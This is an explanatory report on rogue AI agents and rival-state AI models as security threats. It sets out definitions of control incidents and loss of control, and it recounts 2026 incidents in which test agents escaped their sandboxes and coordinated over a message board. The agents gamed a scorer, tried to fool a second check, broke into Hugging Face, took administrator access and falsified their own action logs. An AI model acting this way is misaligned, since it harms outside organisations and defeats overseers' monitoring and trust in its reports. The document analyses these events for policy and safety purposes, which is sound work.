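# Rogue AI agents and AI models from rival states as national security threats

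## The basic ideas behind the two threats

Governments, especially the US government, now treat rogue AI agents and AI models from rival states as national security threats. A rogue AI agent is an AI system able to act on computers that takes significant harmful or forbidden actions that neither its operator nor an attacker instructed. A rival-state model is an AI model developed in a country that the speaker's government treats as an adversary, either by the state or by a company under its law. *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026) describes how AI agents broke out of evaluations and reached real systems in the summer of 2026. On June 16, 2026, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download. The US standards agency NIST later assessed it through its Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

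Both examples are security questions in large part because of how such systems develop their behavior, though neither looks much like an attack by one country on another.

### Models, weights and agents

An AI model is a computer program that turns inputs into outputs such as text, code or predictions. Most current models learned to do this from examples. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review written with guidance from more than 100 experts, describes how. Developers feed billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or audio through a network of connected nodes, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections whenever the network makes a mistake. Those strengths are the model's weights, a very long list of numbers that largely determines what the model produces from an input. This first stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months on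 tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the model, often through reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. A cheaper technique, distillation, trains a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a stronger "teacher". It matters to rivalry between states because the teacher can be a competitor's model.

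A model learns its behaviour in training rather than from rules that engineers wrote, and even its developers find it hard to work out that behaviour from the weights. Inspectors therefore mostly have to test a model to find out whether it tends to overstep its instructions or contains a backdoor, meaning hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present.

Many developers keep their weights private and sell access over the internet, which lets them cut off a customer or withdraw a model. GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, which means anyone can download the weights, run them on their own machines and modify them, and Z.ai cannot recall the copies. By August 14, according to NIST, the company had released a successor, GLM-5.3. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term "open source" for models whose developers also publish such things as the training data and source code, though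 people still disagree about exactly which parts must be public.

A model on its own only produces output. It becomes an AI agent when developers connect it to software, known as scaffolding, that lets it act. The operator gives the agent a goal, and the model proposes a step, such as running a command or opening a web page. The scaffolding carries out the step and returns the result to the model, which then proposes the next one. This repeats until the task ends. According to *Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, agents differ from ordinary software because they interpret their inputs and select their own actions instead of executing instructions fixed in advance. An organisation that uses an agent therefore has to trust its judgement as well as its execution.

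This design has two weaknesses. The agent reads web pages, emails and files in much the same way as it reads its operator's instructions, so an attacker can plant instructions in that material for it to follow. The operator also specifies the goal but not the steps, so the agent may take steps that the operator would have forbidden if asked.

### Misalignment, evaluations and sandboxes

Misalignment is a gap between what an AI system pursues and what its developer or operator intended. Bengio and colleagues define it as a propensity, meaning a tendency to use capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions, values or norms. They distinguish two ways training can produce it. First, developers may reward an imperfect stand-in for what they want. An agent rewarded whenever its code passes a set of checks, for instance, may learn to tamper with the checks. Second, the system may learn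 a goal that fits all its training examples but generalises badly. An agent that was allowed to use any file it could reach during training may later use files without permission.

A capability evaluation is a systematic test of what a system can do, such as whether it can find security flaws in software. It does not measure how readily the system uses that ability without being asked. Testers usually run dangerous evaluations in a sandbox, an enclosure that restricts the system's effect on the outside world, for example by limiting its internet access. The escapes of summer 2026 caused such concern because the systems escaped from the sandboxes meant to make testing safe.

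Evaluations can overstate or understate what an AI system can do. Test scores often exaggerate how useful a system is in practice, because real work is messier than a benchmark. But Bengio and colleagues also report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed before release. A bad result is fairly strong evidence of a problem, while a clean result is weaker evidence that there isn't one.

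Five bodies that carry out such tests, or advise on security, recur in the debate:

- CAISSI, part of NIST, tests American and foreign models and is the AI industry's main point of contact in the US government. It was once the US AI Safety Institute, until the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* announced its conversion into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the name it kept until 2026.
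- The National Security Agency (NSA) is the US signals intelligence agency, and it has its own Super Intelligence Security Center.
- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps to protect US civilian government networks and critical infrastructure. With the NSA and cyber agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, CISA (2026) published guidance on the careful adoption of AI agents in May.
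- The UK AI Security Institute is the British government's testing and research body. UK AISI has worked with partner institutes abroad on common methods for testing agents.
- METR is an independent American non-profit that evaluates what AI agents can do and what risks they pose.

The extra "S" in CAISSI comes from President Trump's September 2026 order that federal agencies replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI, as Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. AI developers typically use the term for a hypothetical intellect beyond human ability, but in US government documents from late 2026 it means ordinary AI. Some agencies have kept writing "AI".

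### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

Security analysts commonly break risk into parts so that they can see where to intervene. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) applies to AI a version that is standard in US intelligence and homeland security work:

Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence

Threat = Intent × Capability

Risk can be expressed as threat multiplied by vulnerability and consequence. Threat covers the actors who might do harm, their aims and their means. Vulnerability covers the weaknesses that let them succeed, and consequence covers the damage that follows. Because the terms are multiplied, bringing any one of them close to zero lowers the overall risk. Polio vaccination, for example, left the virus in existence but greatly reduced the number of people it could infect. Cold War hotlines made the superpowers less vulnerable to misreading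 each other, while arms treaties sought to limit the damage if they did. The Federation of American Scientists warns against taking the formula literally, because attackers adapt to defences and the terms are not independent.

The scheme works fairly well for a hostile state. Suppose an intelligence service wants to close a foreign port (intent) and has skilled hackers (capability), the port runs outdated software (vulnerability), and a shutdown would stop food imports for a week (consequence). Now suppose the port's own contractor sets an AI agent to check the software for faults, and the agent goes beyond its task and shuts down the live system. Capability, vulnerability and consequence may be the same as in the first case. But neither the contractor nor the company that built the agent wanted the shutdown, and people dispute whether the agent "wanted" anything. If intent is therefore scored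 as zero, the formula gives zero risk, even though the port has closed.

One solution is to classify the agent as a vulnerability instead of a threat, treating it as a faulty component in the contractor's own systems. This works for an agent that accidentally gets through a gap in security, but less well for one that keeps looking for other ways through after someone closes the gap. The Federation of American Scientists accepts that the line between threat and vulnerability may blur with powerful AI.

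Another approach is to treat the AI as an actor with its own aims. The usual argument for this is that systems with very different objectives may adopt similar intermediate strategies, called convergent instrumental goals, because those strategies help with almost any objective. The standard example is avoiding shutdown, since a system cannot achieve its objective once it is switched off. In controlled experiments, some models have resisted shutdown or manipulated the conditions of their own evaluation. Critics reply that many of these experiments used artificial settings and explicitly prompted the model to pursue a goal, so they show that a model can behave this way but not that it is likely to do so unprompted in ordinary use.

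The most workable fix is probably to replace intent with propensity, the term Bengio and colleagues use in defining misalignment. Testers can estimate propensity as a rate without settling what, if anything, the system intends. If an agent seriously oversteps its limits in one task out of 10,000, and its users run a million tasks a day, they should expect about 100 such events daily, even if the agent has no hostile intent. However, a rate measured in tests may not hold in real use, particularly for models that can tell when they are being tested.

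### Four situations that public debate runs together

The question of who wanted the harm also separates four situations that news reports and political speeches often lump together as "dangerous AI".

| Situation | Who wants the harmful action? | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | The person using the AI | The AI helps its own user to do harm |
| Hijacking | An outside attacker | Someone else's agent carries out the attacker's instructions |
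| Uninstructed action | Neither the operator nor an attacker | The agent goes beyond its task or its limits |
| State-built or state-steered model | A government, if anyone | A state shapes the model, or could use its hold over the developer |

Misuse includes the work of state hackers as well as criminals. Bengio and colleagues note that AI companies' security analyses indicate that groups associated with states use AI tools in cyber operations. These tools may well come from the country under attack. Officials were already testing for hijacking before the summer's escapes. In May, NIST (2026) described how its centre was building hijacking evaluations with realistic environments and automated attacks.

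Official schemes classify AI incidents differently. A NIST proposal put attacks on AI systems in one category and harm from "misuse or malfunction" in another, which groups a criminal's use of a chatbot with the actions of a rogue agent. That is too coarse for security purposes. A later document, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), makes a more useful distinction. Its term "control incident" covers only significant actions that neither the operator nor an adversary directed. An agent that follows planted instructions, or whose model contains a deliberate backdoor, counts as instructed because somebody intended the result.

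The distinction matters because each cause requires a different response. A company might find that its agent has copied customer records to an unknown server, and the server log could look identical in all four cases. If an employee told the agent to do it, the company needs to deal with the employee. If a doctored email caused it, the company needs to control what the agent reads and what it may do afterwards. If the agent did it without being instructed, the developer has to retrain it or confine it more tightly, and every other customer of the same model may have the same problem. If the model's maker built the behaviour in, the company should stop using the model.

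State-built models fit the table a little awkwardly because their row concerns where a model comes from, while the other three concern who instructed an action. A single case can therefore fall into more than one category. If a European hospital runs GLM-5.2, criminals could hijack the model, or it could take an uninstructed action, without any involvement from Beijing. Chinese hackers using an American model would be a case of misuse. Origin itself is the danger in the case of backdoors and "malign foreign influence", which CAISI is responsible for looking for in adversaries' systems.

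### How defence planning came to include AI as a possible threat actor

Military planners have long been used to threats from people, whether in hostile states, terrorist organizations or criminal groups. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), written at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, calls this focus on human adversaries a blind spot. It argues that a powerful AI outside human control could be a new class of threat actor. Deterrence works on an adversary who perceives a threat, weighs the costs and changes course to avoid punishment, and there is little reason to assume that such an AI would do any of this.

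The evidence Generous and colleagues cited in November 2025 came mostly from research and company documents. Studies had found that models could deceive human overseers, could outdo people at personalised persuasion and showed some potential to copy themselves to new computers. Leading developers acknowledged in their own policies that such abilities, combined and scaled up, might cause large-scale devastation. Generous and colleagues did not claim that this was about to happen, and they accepted that an uncontrollable AI might be unlikely in the near term. But defence programmes move slowly. The first submarine of the US Navy's Columbia class, begun in 2020, is due for completion in 2031, and the class is to serve until late in the century. Defence planners working on that timescale have little reason to leave out a threat just because it is unlikely in the near term.

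Not everyone accepts that an AI system could be a threat actor in its own right. The Federation of American Scientists describes three camps in a study that received funding from the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. One camp considers AI overhyped. Another considers it a powerful but "normal" technology, so the threat actor is still a human with a better tool. Only the third expects AI systems autonomous enough to count as actors themselves. Much of the disagreement over whether defence planning should include rogue AI comes from these different forecasts.

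In joint guidance issued in October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA take no position on what an AI agent wants. They advise developers to design their security expecting agents to frequently find and exploit weaknesses in it, which is how network defenders already think about human intruders. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) describes the document as the federal government's most detailed cybersecurity guidance on securing the sandboxes used in AI tests, though compliance is voluntary.

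## When an AI agent counts as rogue

News reports apply the word "rogue" to very different events. Furze's *Rogue AI* (September 2026) gives some examples: three of the largest AI labs admitted that their models had broken into other organisations' systems, a swarm of agents took 2,500 personnel records from a government in the Asia-Pacific, and somebody's AI assistant bumped a stranger off a waitlist at an Australian gym. Furze asks whether the AIs were really going rogue. If criminals launched the swarm, that was misuse, and the gym assistant may have done what its owner hoped. A company deciding whether to call the authorities needs a narrower term, and three US agencies published one in October 2026.

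### The official definition, part by part

NIST, NSA and CISA wrote mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. They define a control incident as one or more agents taking significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. Those limits may be explicit or implicit, but they must be intended to define the task or ensure human oversight. The definition doesn't require harm outside the organisation, so an agent that disables its own monitoring inside a laboratory could cause a control incident without reaching the internet.

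"Significant" is the vaguest part, because the agencies set no threshold for it. They note that severity depends on what the agent did and how far it affected systems inside or outside the organisation. They leave a common severity score to future work and, in the meantime, ask each organisation to draw up its own criteria. Two labs could therefore count the same behaviour differently, which makes their totals hard to compare.

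An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it, even if someone gave the agent the goal it serves. Suppose a manager tells an agent to finish a report by noon, and the agent uses a colleague's password to get the figures. The manager set the goal but never directed the agent to use the password, so the action is uninstructed. If the goal also had to be uninstructed, almost nothing would qualify, because every agent starts from a goal that somebody gave it.

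The agencies apply a looser test to attackers than to operators. In their footnote on hijacked and backdoored agents, they count any actions "resulting from" the planted text or the backdoor as instructed. Suppose an attacker's planted text asks only for a customer list, and the agent disables an alarm while fetching it. Disabling the alarm presumably counts as instructed too, so it probably isn't a control incident, even though an agent that goes further than its operator wanted does cause one.

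That asymmetry makes practical sense, because the owner of a hijacked agent first has to shut the attacker out. But it also means investigators can't be sure they have a control incident until they have ruled out an attacker, and a well-hidden backdoor is hard to rule out. Responders may have to contain an agent well before they know which kind of incident it is.

The last part of the definition concerns the operator's limits, which can be explicit or implicit. An explicit limit might be a written rule against using the internet. An implicit limit is one that any reasonable person would assume, such as not attacking another company. The definition includes implicit limits because nobody can list everything an agent shouldn't do. However, they can lead to disputes, since an operator can later claim to have assumed a limit that nobody had considered. Stating the task's scope and restrictions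 clearly, as the agencies advise, would reduce such disputes.

A near-miss is an event that did not become a control incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so. For example, a firewall might stop an agent from sending files out of its sandbox, or an engineer might discover that a sandbox had a working internet connection all week, which the agent never used. The second example involves no misbehaviour, but it seems to fit the definition, and it reveals a gap that the next agent might find. Near-misses are useful only if somebody notices them, and Verma argues that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with what AI systems can do.

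### Control incidents and cybersecurity incidents

The agencies distinguish a control incident, in which an AI system is the source, from a cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system or its information is the target. A control incident can still look much like an ordinary hack. NIST's existing definition of a cybersecurity incident, which also appears in US law, covers events that unlawfully endanger the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or of the systems that hold it.

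An event can be both a control incident and a cybersecurity incident. If a lab's agent breaks into a retailer's customer database without instruction, the lab has had a control incident and the retailer has had a cybersecurity incident. A criminal gang that encrypts a hospital's files has caused only a cybersecurity incident. The agencies also give examples of control incidents outside the cyber domain, such as an agent moving physical machinery without authority, contacting outsiders or making unauthorised payments.

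The two definitions also treat failed attempts differently. An imminent threat counts as a cybersecurity incident, but if an agent only comes close to compromising its operator's limits, the agencies call that a near-miss. A security team could therefore record a blocked break-in as an incident while an AI team records it as a near-miss. The older cybersecurity definition also includes breaches of an organisation's security and acceptable-use policies, so the two definitions may overlap more in practice than the agencies' examples suggest.

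NIST also uses a wider term, "SI incidents". Its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) uses the term for attacks, misuse and malfunction, so a hijacked agent falls within this broad category but outside the narrow one.

### What the agent did, how bad it was and whether anyone can stop it

The October definition determines whether an event belongs in a particular category, but it provides little information about what the agent did or how worrying the event is. Other schemes cover those questions.

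*Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026), a LessWrong post for a general audience, divides such activity into four types: breaking in, breaking out, full escape and insider infiltration. Sourbut worried that loose talk of "rogue AI" would lead people to overreact in some ways and underreact in others. Breaking in means gaining unauthorised access to a system, by technical means or by trickery, as human hackers do every day. Breaking out means getting past the limits meant to contain the agent. Sourbut considers full escape and insider infiltration hypothetical but perhaps close. On an ordinary reading, an agent in full escape would be running where its developer could no longer reach it, and an agent engaged in insider infiltration would be abusing a trusted place inside an organisation.

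The difference between breaking in and breaking out is easy to miss in news coverage. In early August, Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* pointed out that only one of the incidents publicly known at the time involved an AI breaking out. In that incident, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An agent can break in without breaking out if its testers accidentally leave it connected to the internet. Better containment would fix that mistake, but we still wouldn't know why the agent attacked a stranger's computer once it had the chance.

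Two events of the same type can differ enormously in the harm they do. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, therefore sort events by damage. They place them on two axes: severity, meaning how many people an event affects and how badly, and persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm. From 12 scenarios in the research literature they derive three degrees:

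- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience but is relatively easy to contain.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage or suffering. People can still contain it, though perhaps at great cost.
- Strict loss of control is maximally severe and permanent. The standard example is human extinction.

The line between Deviation and Bounded loss of control comes from the economic threshold that US agencies use to identify national-level events in their Strategic National Risk Assessment, so this scheme is the one most directly tied to national security. On its 0-to-100 severity scale, $1.4 billion in damage scores 62 and $555 trillion scores 100. These figures fit a logarithmic scale on which each extra point multiplies the damage by about 1.4.

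Stix and colleagues warn that their boundaries are not exact. They also used economic impact as a stand-in for both severity and persistence, so the two axes are not really independent. The middle degree, Bounded loss of control, is extremely broad. It could include both a long regional blackout and a war that killed millions, though no government would plan for them in the same way.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk*, published in February 2026, addresses how a government could recognise growing danger before a disaster. The institute, a Californian think tank, borrows a method called indications and warning from intelligence agencies. Analysts list indicators, which are patterns to watch for, and then look for indications, which are documented cases of those patterns. The seven indicators are scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preserving behaviour,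 unauthorised acquisition of resources, pursuit of a wrongly learned goal, and gradual drift in a model's behaviour.

The levels that go with the indicators run from 0 to 5 and mostly rate the whole body of evidence rather than the severity of individual incidents. At Level 1, indications appear only in research or controlled tests. Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same indicator, raise the level to 2, and consistent patterns across different uses raise it to 3. Level 4 involves widespread incidents, strategic concealment, measurable harm or several indicators in one case. At Level 5, the means of control have failed, corrective measures don't work and harm occurs on a large scale.

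The incidents of summer 2026 are hard to place on this ladder. Its lower steps separate tests from real use. According to Transformer, all the incidents reported by early August happened during tests of cyber capabilities, but the agents reached real organisations. Level 1 seems too low for a test that harms an outsider, and the step for incidents in real use doesn't quite fit either.

### How much control has to be lost

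"Loss of control" causes more confusion than "control incident", because people use it for anything from a broken rule to human extinction. The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio and colleagues, uses it only for AI systems that operate outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The report classes this as a risk from malfunctions, separate from malicious use. The Institute for Security and Technology defines it more broadly, as a system diverging so far from its authorised constraints that its human operator can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse the unwanted results. Only the institute's definition covers a case where the operator can't stop the system but someone else can, such as the company that owns the server.

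A 2025 bill from US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would set a much lower threshold. Any of several kinds of behaviour would count as a "loss-of-control scenario", including operating beyond the scope that the designers or operators intended. Read literally, that covers the agent that borrows a colleague's password to finish a report. Stix and colleagues report further disagreements between definitions. Some require an AI more intelligent than humans, while others require only a sufficiently capable machine. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not necessarily treat loss of control as permanent.

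These differences matter legally because California's Senate Bill 53 includes loss of control among the critical safety incidents that leading developers should identify, respond to and report. A broad definition could overwhelm regulators with reports of minor rule-breaking, and Stix and colleagues worry that false alarms would make people dismiss the whole subject as speculation. Under a very narrow definition, reports might come too late to be much use. That is a good reason to use "control incident" for events that people can still investigate and fix, and to reserve "loss of control" for the far worse outcome.

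### Six hard cases

We assume that in each case below the damage stays within one or two organisations and that, except in the last case, somebody can still switch the agent off. The last column applies the definitions of Bengio and colleagues and of the Institute for Security and Technology, which agree on the first five cases.

| Case | Control incident? | Sourbut's type | Apollo degree | Loss of control? |
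|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent deletes a live database by mistake | Usually | None | Deviation | No |
| An agent breaks a rule to finish its task | Yes, if the breach is significant | Depends on the rule | Deviation | No |
| An agent follows text that an attacker planted | No | Breaking in, if it enters another system | Outside the scale | No |
| A state's hackers tell their agent to attack | No | Breaking in, but on orders | Outside the scale | No |
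| Testers tell an agent that it is in a simulation when it isn't | Usually | Breaking in | Deviation | No |
| An agent runs on after its operator has abandoned it | Not if it keeps to its task | Closest to full escape | Deviation, while the harm is small | Possibly |

Few people would call an agent rogue for clumsily deleting a database, but it counts as rogue under the agencies' definition, which doesn't depend on anything like intent. Every operator expects live data to survive a clean-up, so the deletion compromises an implicit limit. If the operator had typed the name of the wrong database, the agent would not count as rogue, because it would have deleted what it was directed to delete. Neither case fits Sourbut's types, since the agent already had access and never crossed a boundary.

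An agent breaking a rule to finish its task is the clearest control incident of the six cases. The type of incident depends on which rule the agent broke. Escaping a sandbox counts as breaking out, and using stolen credentials on another company's server counts as breaking in. Switching off a log is neither, though it may worry a safety team just as much.

Hijacked agents and state hackers' agents fall outside the Apollo scale because a person is steering them, whereas Stix and colleagues expect loss of control to begin with misalignment or some other malfunction. State hackers are also the operators of their agent, so it does not break its operator's limits when it attacks for them, even if the company that built the model forbids such use. If the agent then spread to a hospital that the hackers had told it to avoid, that would be a control incident, though the hackers would be unlikely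 to report it.

The simulation case is the most disputed, and versions of it happened in 2026. Suppose testers tell an agent to attack practice machines and assure it that nothing it can reach is real. Through an oversight the agent has internet access, and it breaks into a company. If the testers gave it the company's address by mistake, the attack was instructed. If the agent found the company itself, the attack was not instructed and violated an implicit limit on the exercise. It is a control incident despite the testers' mistake, because the agencies' own examples include an agent exploiting "a weakness or misconfiguration introduced by human error". What the agent was led to believe still matters for judging the model, since attacking a machine because of a false assurance is less alarming than attacking one despite clear signs that it is real.

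Unlike in the usual case, an abandoned agent can have nobody in charge of it without there being a control incident. For example, someone might set up an agent to trade small sums online, give it money to pay for its own server, and then lose interest. As long as the agent keeps trading within its original limits, it takes no uninstructed action. Having nobody in charge meets half of Bengio and colleagues' definition. The other half depends on how hard it would be to regain control, so the agent doesn't qualify if the server company can close the account in five minutes. The institute's definition also requires the agent to have strayed from its authorised limits. The official definition is weakest here because it depends on an operator who still sets limits. It would fit just as badly for so-called sovereign agents, which run without an owner.

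### The dispute over the word "rogue"

The agencies use the term "control incident", but the trade press soon used the more dramatic "rogue", as in the headline of Townsend (2026), *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*. By then people had been arguing about the word for months. In *Going rogue*, Haggstrom describes a July 25 article whose headline stated that OpenAI's models had not gone "rogue" when they broke into Hugging Face. Haggstrom, by contrast, considers that incident "the clearest warning shot so far" that AI may be approaching catastrophically dangerous levels.

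Critics object first that the word "rogue" implies a will. A cybersecurity expert quoted in Loughborough University's *AI models 'escaping' test lab isn't evidence of rogue AI* accepts that the models showed serious capability but insists that this is not the same as intent. On this view, an agent that gets out of a poorly built enclosure has not chosen to escape. The expert blames careless engineers and "a system doing exactly what it was told to do".

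The second objection is that calling an agent "rogue" hides who was at fault. Newport, in *Has AI Gone Rogue?*, calls it "spectacularly negligent" to give an agent powerful hacking tools and let it run for days with no attempt to monitor it. Newport adds that companies could build AI systems that plan differently but chose a design that is bad at planning. Goncalves De Oliviera, in *What do the latest "rogue AI" security incidents mean for businesses?*, is also sceptical of the "gone rogue" story, but accepts that the incidents have turned a largely theoretical concern into a practical one for businesses. The wording also affects a company's reputation, because saying that a model went rogue makes the product sound formidable, while saying that the company left the test connected to the internet makes the company sound careless.

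Defenders of the word "rogue" reply that it describes a system's behavior without implying a motive. *AI gone wild*, from Tom's Guide, explains that researchers who say a model has "gone rogue" do not mean that it is conscious. Sourbut uses the term throughout while declining to discuss why AI systems behave this way. Ordinary English also uses the word without implying intent, as in "rogue wave".

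The defenders are right about will. The claim that the agents did exactly as they were told is weak, because it confuses the goal they were given with the action they took. No one told them to break into a company to solve the test they were assigned.

Newport's charge of negligence is much stronger, but it is compatible with the claim that the agents behaved badly. If a dog bites a visitor because its owner left the gate open, the owner is to blame, but the visitor still has good reason to ask whether the dog tends to bite. One way to separate the model's effect from the sandbox's is to put different models in the same faulty sandbox. *Models Don't Go Rogue*, a Cybernetic Forests essay against the word "rogue", reports that about 95% of the agents involved in the Hugging Face attack came from one of the two models that OpenAI was testing in parallel. That would be good evidence that the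 choice of model mattered as well as the sandbox if OpenAI ran both models in similar numbers, but very little evidence if nearly all the runs used that one model.

The term "control incident" avoids suggesting that the agent has a will, but it doesn't fully solve the problem of negligence. The agencies judge an agent's conduct against the limits its operator set, and a careless operator sets fewer. Counting implicit limits partly corrects for this, but a lab that writes few rules and does little monitoring could still report fewer control incidents than a careful one.

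## What happened in the rogue-agent incidents of 2026

In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) each disclosed that AI agents under test had acted against real organisations or people. All three had set the agents capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag, to prove that it succeeded. The testers ran the models without the filters that normally block help with cyberattacks, because they would learn little about what a model could do if it kept refusing. Their published accounts show, at least roughly, how much of the trouble came from the models and how much from the tests.

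### How OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face

OpenAI's exercise was ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a particular software flaw. The agents ran in separate sandboxes, without direct access to the internet or to each other, but they could reach an internal service that supplied software packages and had internet access. OpenAI's August 26 technical report names two models. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers can buy. The other, a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, did most of the damage. OpenAI had trained it to be highly persistent and to work with other agents.

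The incidents began on May 8, during ordinary training, when an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, which it couldn't open without internet access. It tried to break through the package service to reach the internet, but failed. On May 12, an agent in a similar position left a note on the service asking other agents to upload a missing file. Others found such notes and added their own, turning the service into a message board. By May 26, agents were reaching the internet, partly by using tips from the board.

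OpenAI had several chances to stop this. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others. An internal team noticed the message board and the internet access in late May. On June 27 an alert led responders to an ExploitGym run that was using the board, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On July 4 the agents' activity knocked out the package service, and investigators found that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service, which happened to wipe the board, and restarted the tests on July 7. The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the board or why it mattered.

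By the evening of July 8, agents had a new board, and most of those using it were stuck. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 93% of the tasks that came up there were among 198 that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce correct flags without breaking into anything. Submitting those flags would have earned full marks, because OpenAI's scorer checked only whether a flag was correct. But some agents had read the paper describing ExploitGym, which mentions a second check on how an agent obtained its flag. They assumed that OpenAI used this check too, and spent the next few days trying to fool it.

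METR, the independent evaluator, sent two staff members to OpenAI to investigate, along with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how hundreds of agents divided up the work of cheating. One coordinating agent sent out hundreds of assignments. Some agents agreed to experiments that would probably ruin their chance of passing, so that the rest could learn about the scorer.

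The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this project, because agents reasoned that the company might hold records of earlier test runs. On July 10 an agent found Hugging Face users' login credentials exposed on the internet. The next day agents were running their own commands on the company's production systems, and in under 13 hours they went from one compromised component to administrator-level control across several clusters of machines. They obtained production credentials, four private code repositories and a limited amount of internal data. They also took over an application run by a customer of Modal, a cloud company, and used someone's account at another firm to store credentials and attack tools.

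Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents on July 13 and announced the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI contacted it the next day, as a customer worried about its own data. Meanwhile, agents had turned back to OpenAI's internal network, and by July 19 they had full administrator access to a research cluster, which set off an alert. On July 20 OpenAI linked the activity to the Hugging Face intrusion and told the company. It told the public on July 21, two days after the alert, ten days after the break-in and about eight weeks after staff first saw agents on the internet without permission. On July 20 OpenAI had also described a separate escape, in which it paused an unreleased model that had left its sandbox and posted to GitHub, a code-sharing site, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

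OpenAI blames four patterns of behaviour: reward hacking (completing a task in an unintended way to collect the reward), persistence on impossible tasks, unauthorised communication, and a readiness to adopt other agents' goals. Complex cheating and unauthorised communication both became more common over a training run that contributed to the research model, so training may well have encouraged them.

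The company also accepts that it left its own defences switched off. Its systems for monitoring a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, did not cover the ExploitGym tests. OpenAI says the current version of this monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That claim is a little generous, because OpenAI had by then improved the monitoring specifically to catch the kinds of behaviour seen in this incident. OpenAI also found that agents were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software.

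### What the figures of 1,200 and 700 count

In the METR investigation, Wijk and colleagues counted roughly 1,200 agents that used the main message board between July 8 and July 13. They counted roughly 700 of these as taking part in the attack on Hugging Face. The board was on an internal service, so an agent could post there without reaching the internet. An agent could also take part in the attack without getting inside Hugging Face, by coordinating others or looking for weaknesses, and some may have joined only briefly.

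According to OpenAI, agents ran code on 41 "workers", the Hugging Face programs that process datasets. This is the closest we have to a count of successful intrusions, but it measures how far the intrusion spread through Hugging Face's systems. Either a few agents or many could have been responsible.

The attack on Hugging Face peaked on July 11 and had lost most of its participants by the following morning. Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that it lasted six days, but that is about how long METR followed the message board.

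OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and about 700 of them, at most a few per cent, took part in the attack. That share is the better guide to how often a test like this goes wrong. But most of the other agents never found the message board. Among the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% joined in, which is a better guide to what these models do once their peers have started.

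The research model accounted for about 95% of the attackers, but it is unclear whether it was more prone to attack than GPT-5.6 Sol, because Wijk and colleagues do not say how many agents of each kind OpenAI launched.

### What METR could not establish

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and worked from about 1,300 transcripts, along with more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models. OpenAI chose the period they covered, June 26 to July 13, and could redact non-public information. Wijk and colleagues say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise.

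The agreed scope of METR's investigation left out several of the questions that matter most for national security: how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. It also left out the takeover of OpenAI's own cluster, which happened after the cut-off date. The investigators could not run the research model themselves because OpenAI had shut it down and encrypted it, so they could not replay the incident with one detail changed to see whether the model would still attack.

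METR estimates that its records covered a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Some agents had also falsified parts of their own action logs, and at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained clear evidence of this. Every case the investigators found was a small, obvious trial, but they could not rule out a more thorough forgery, which would have been harder to spot.

Most transcripts were far too long for the three investigators to read, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol analyse them, although about one in twenty of the attacking agents ran on the same model. Its analyses often took the point of view of the agent under review. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocent-looking description, and the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked for a second review, it suggested that the first might have overstated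 the problem, since other agents on the message board had approved the submission. METR found no case of the model lying in its analysis but was not confident that it would have caught one.

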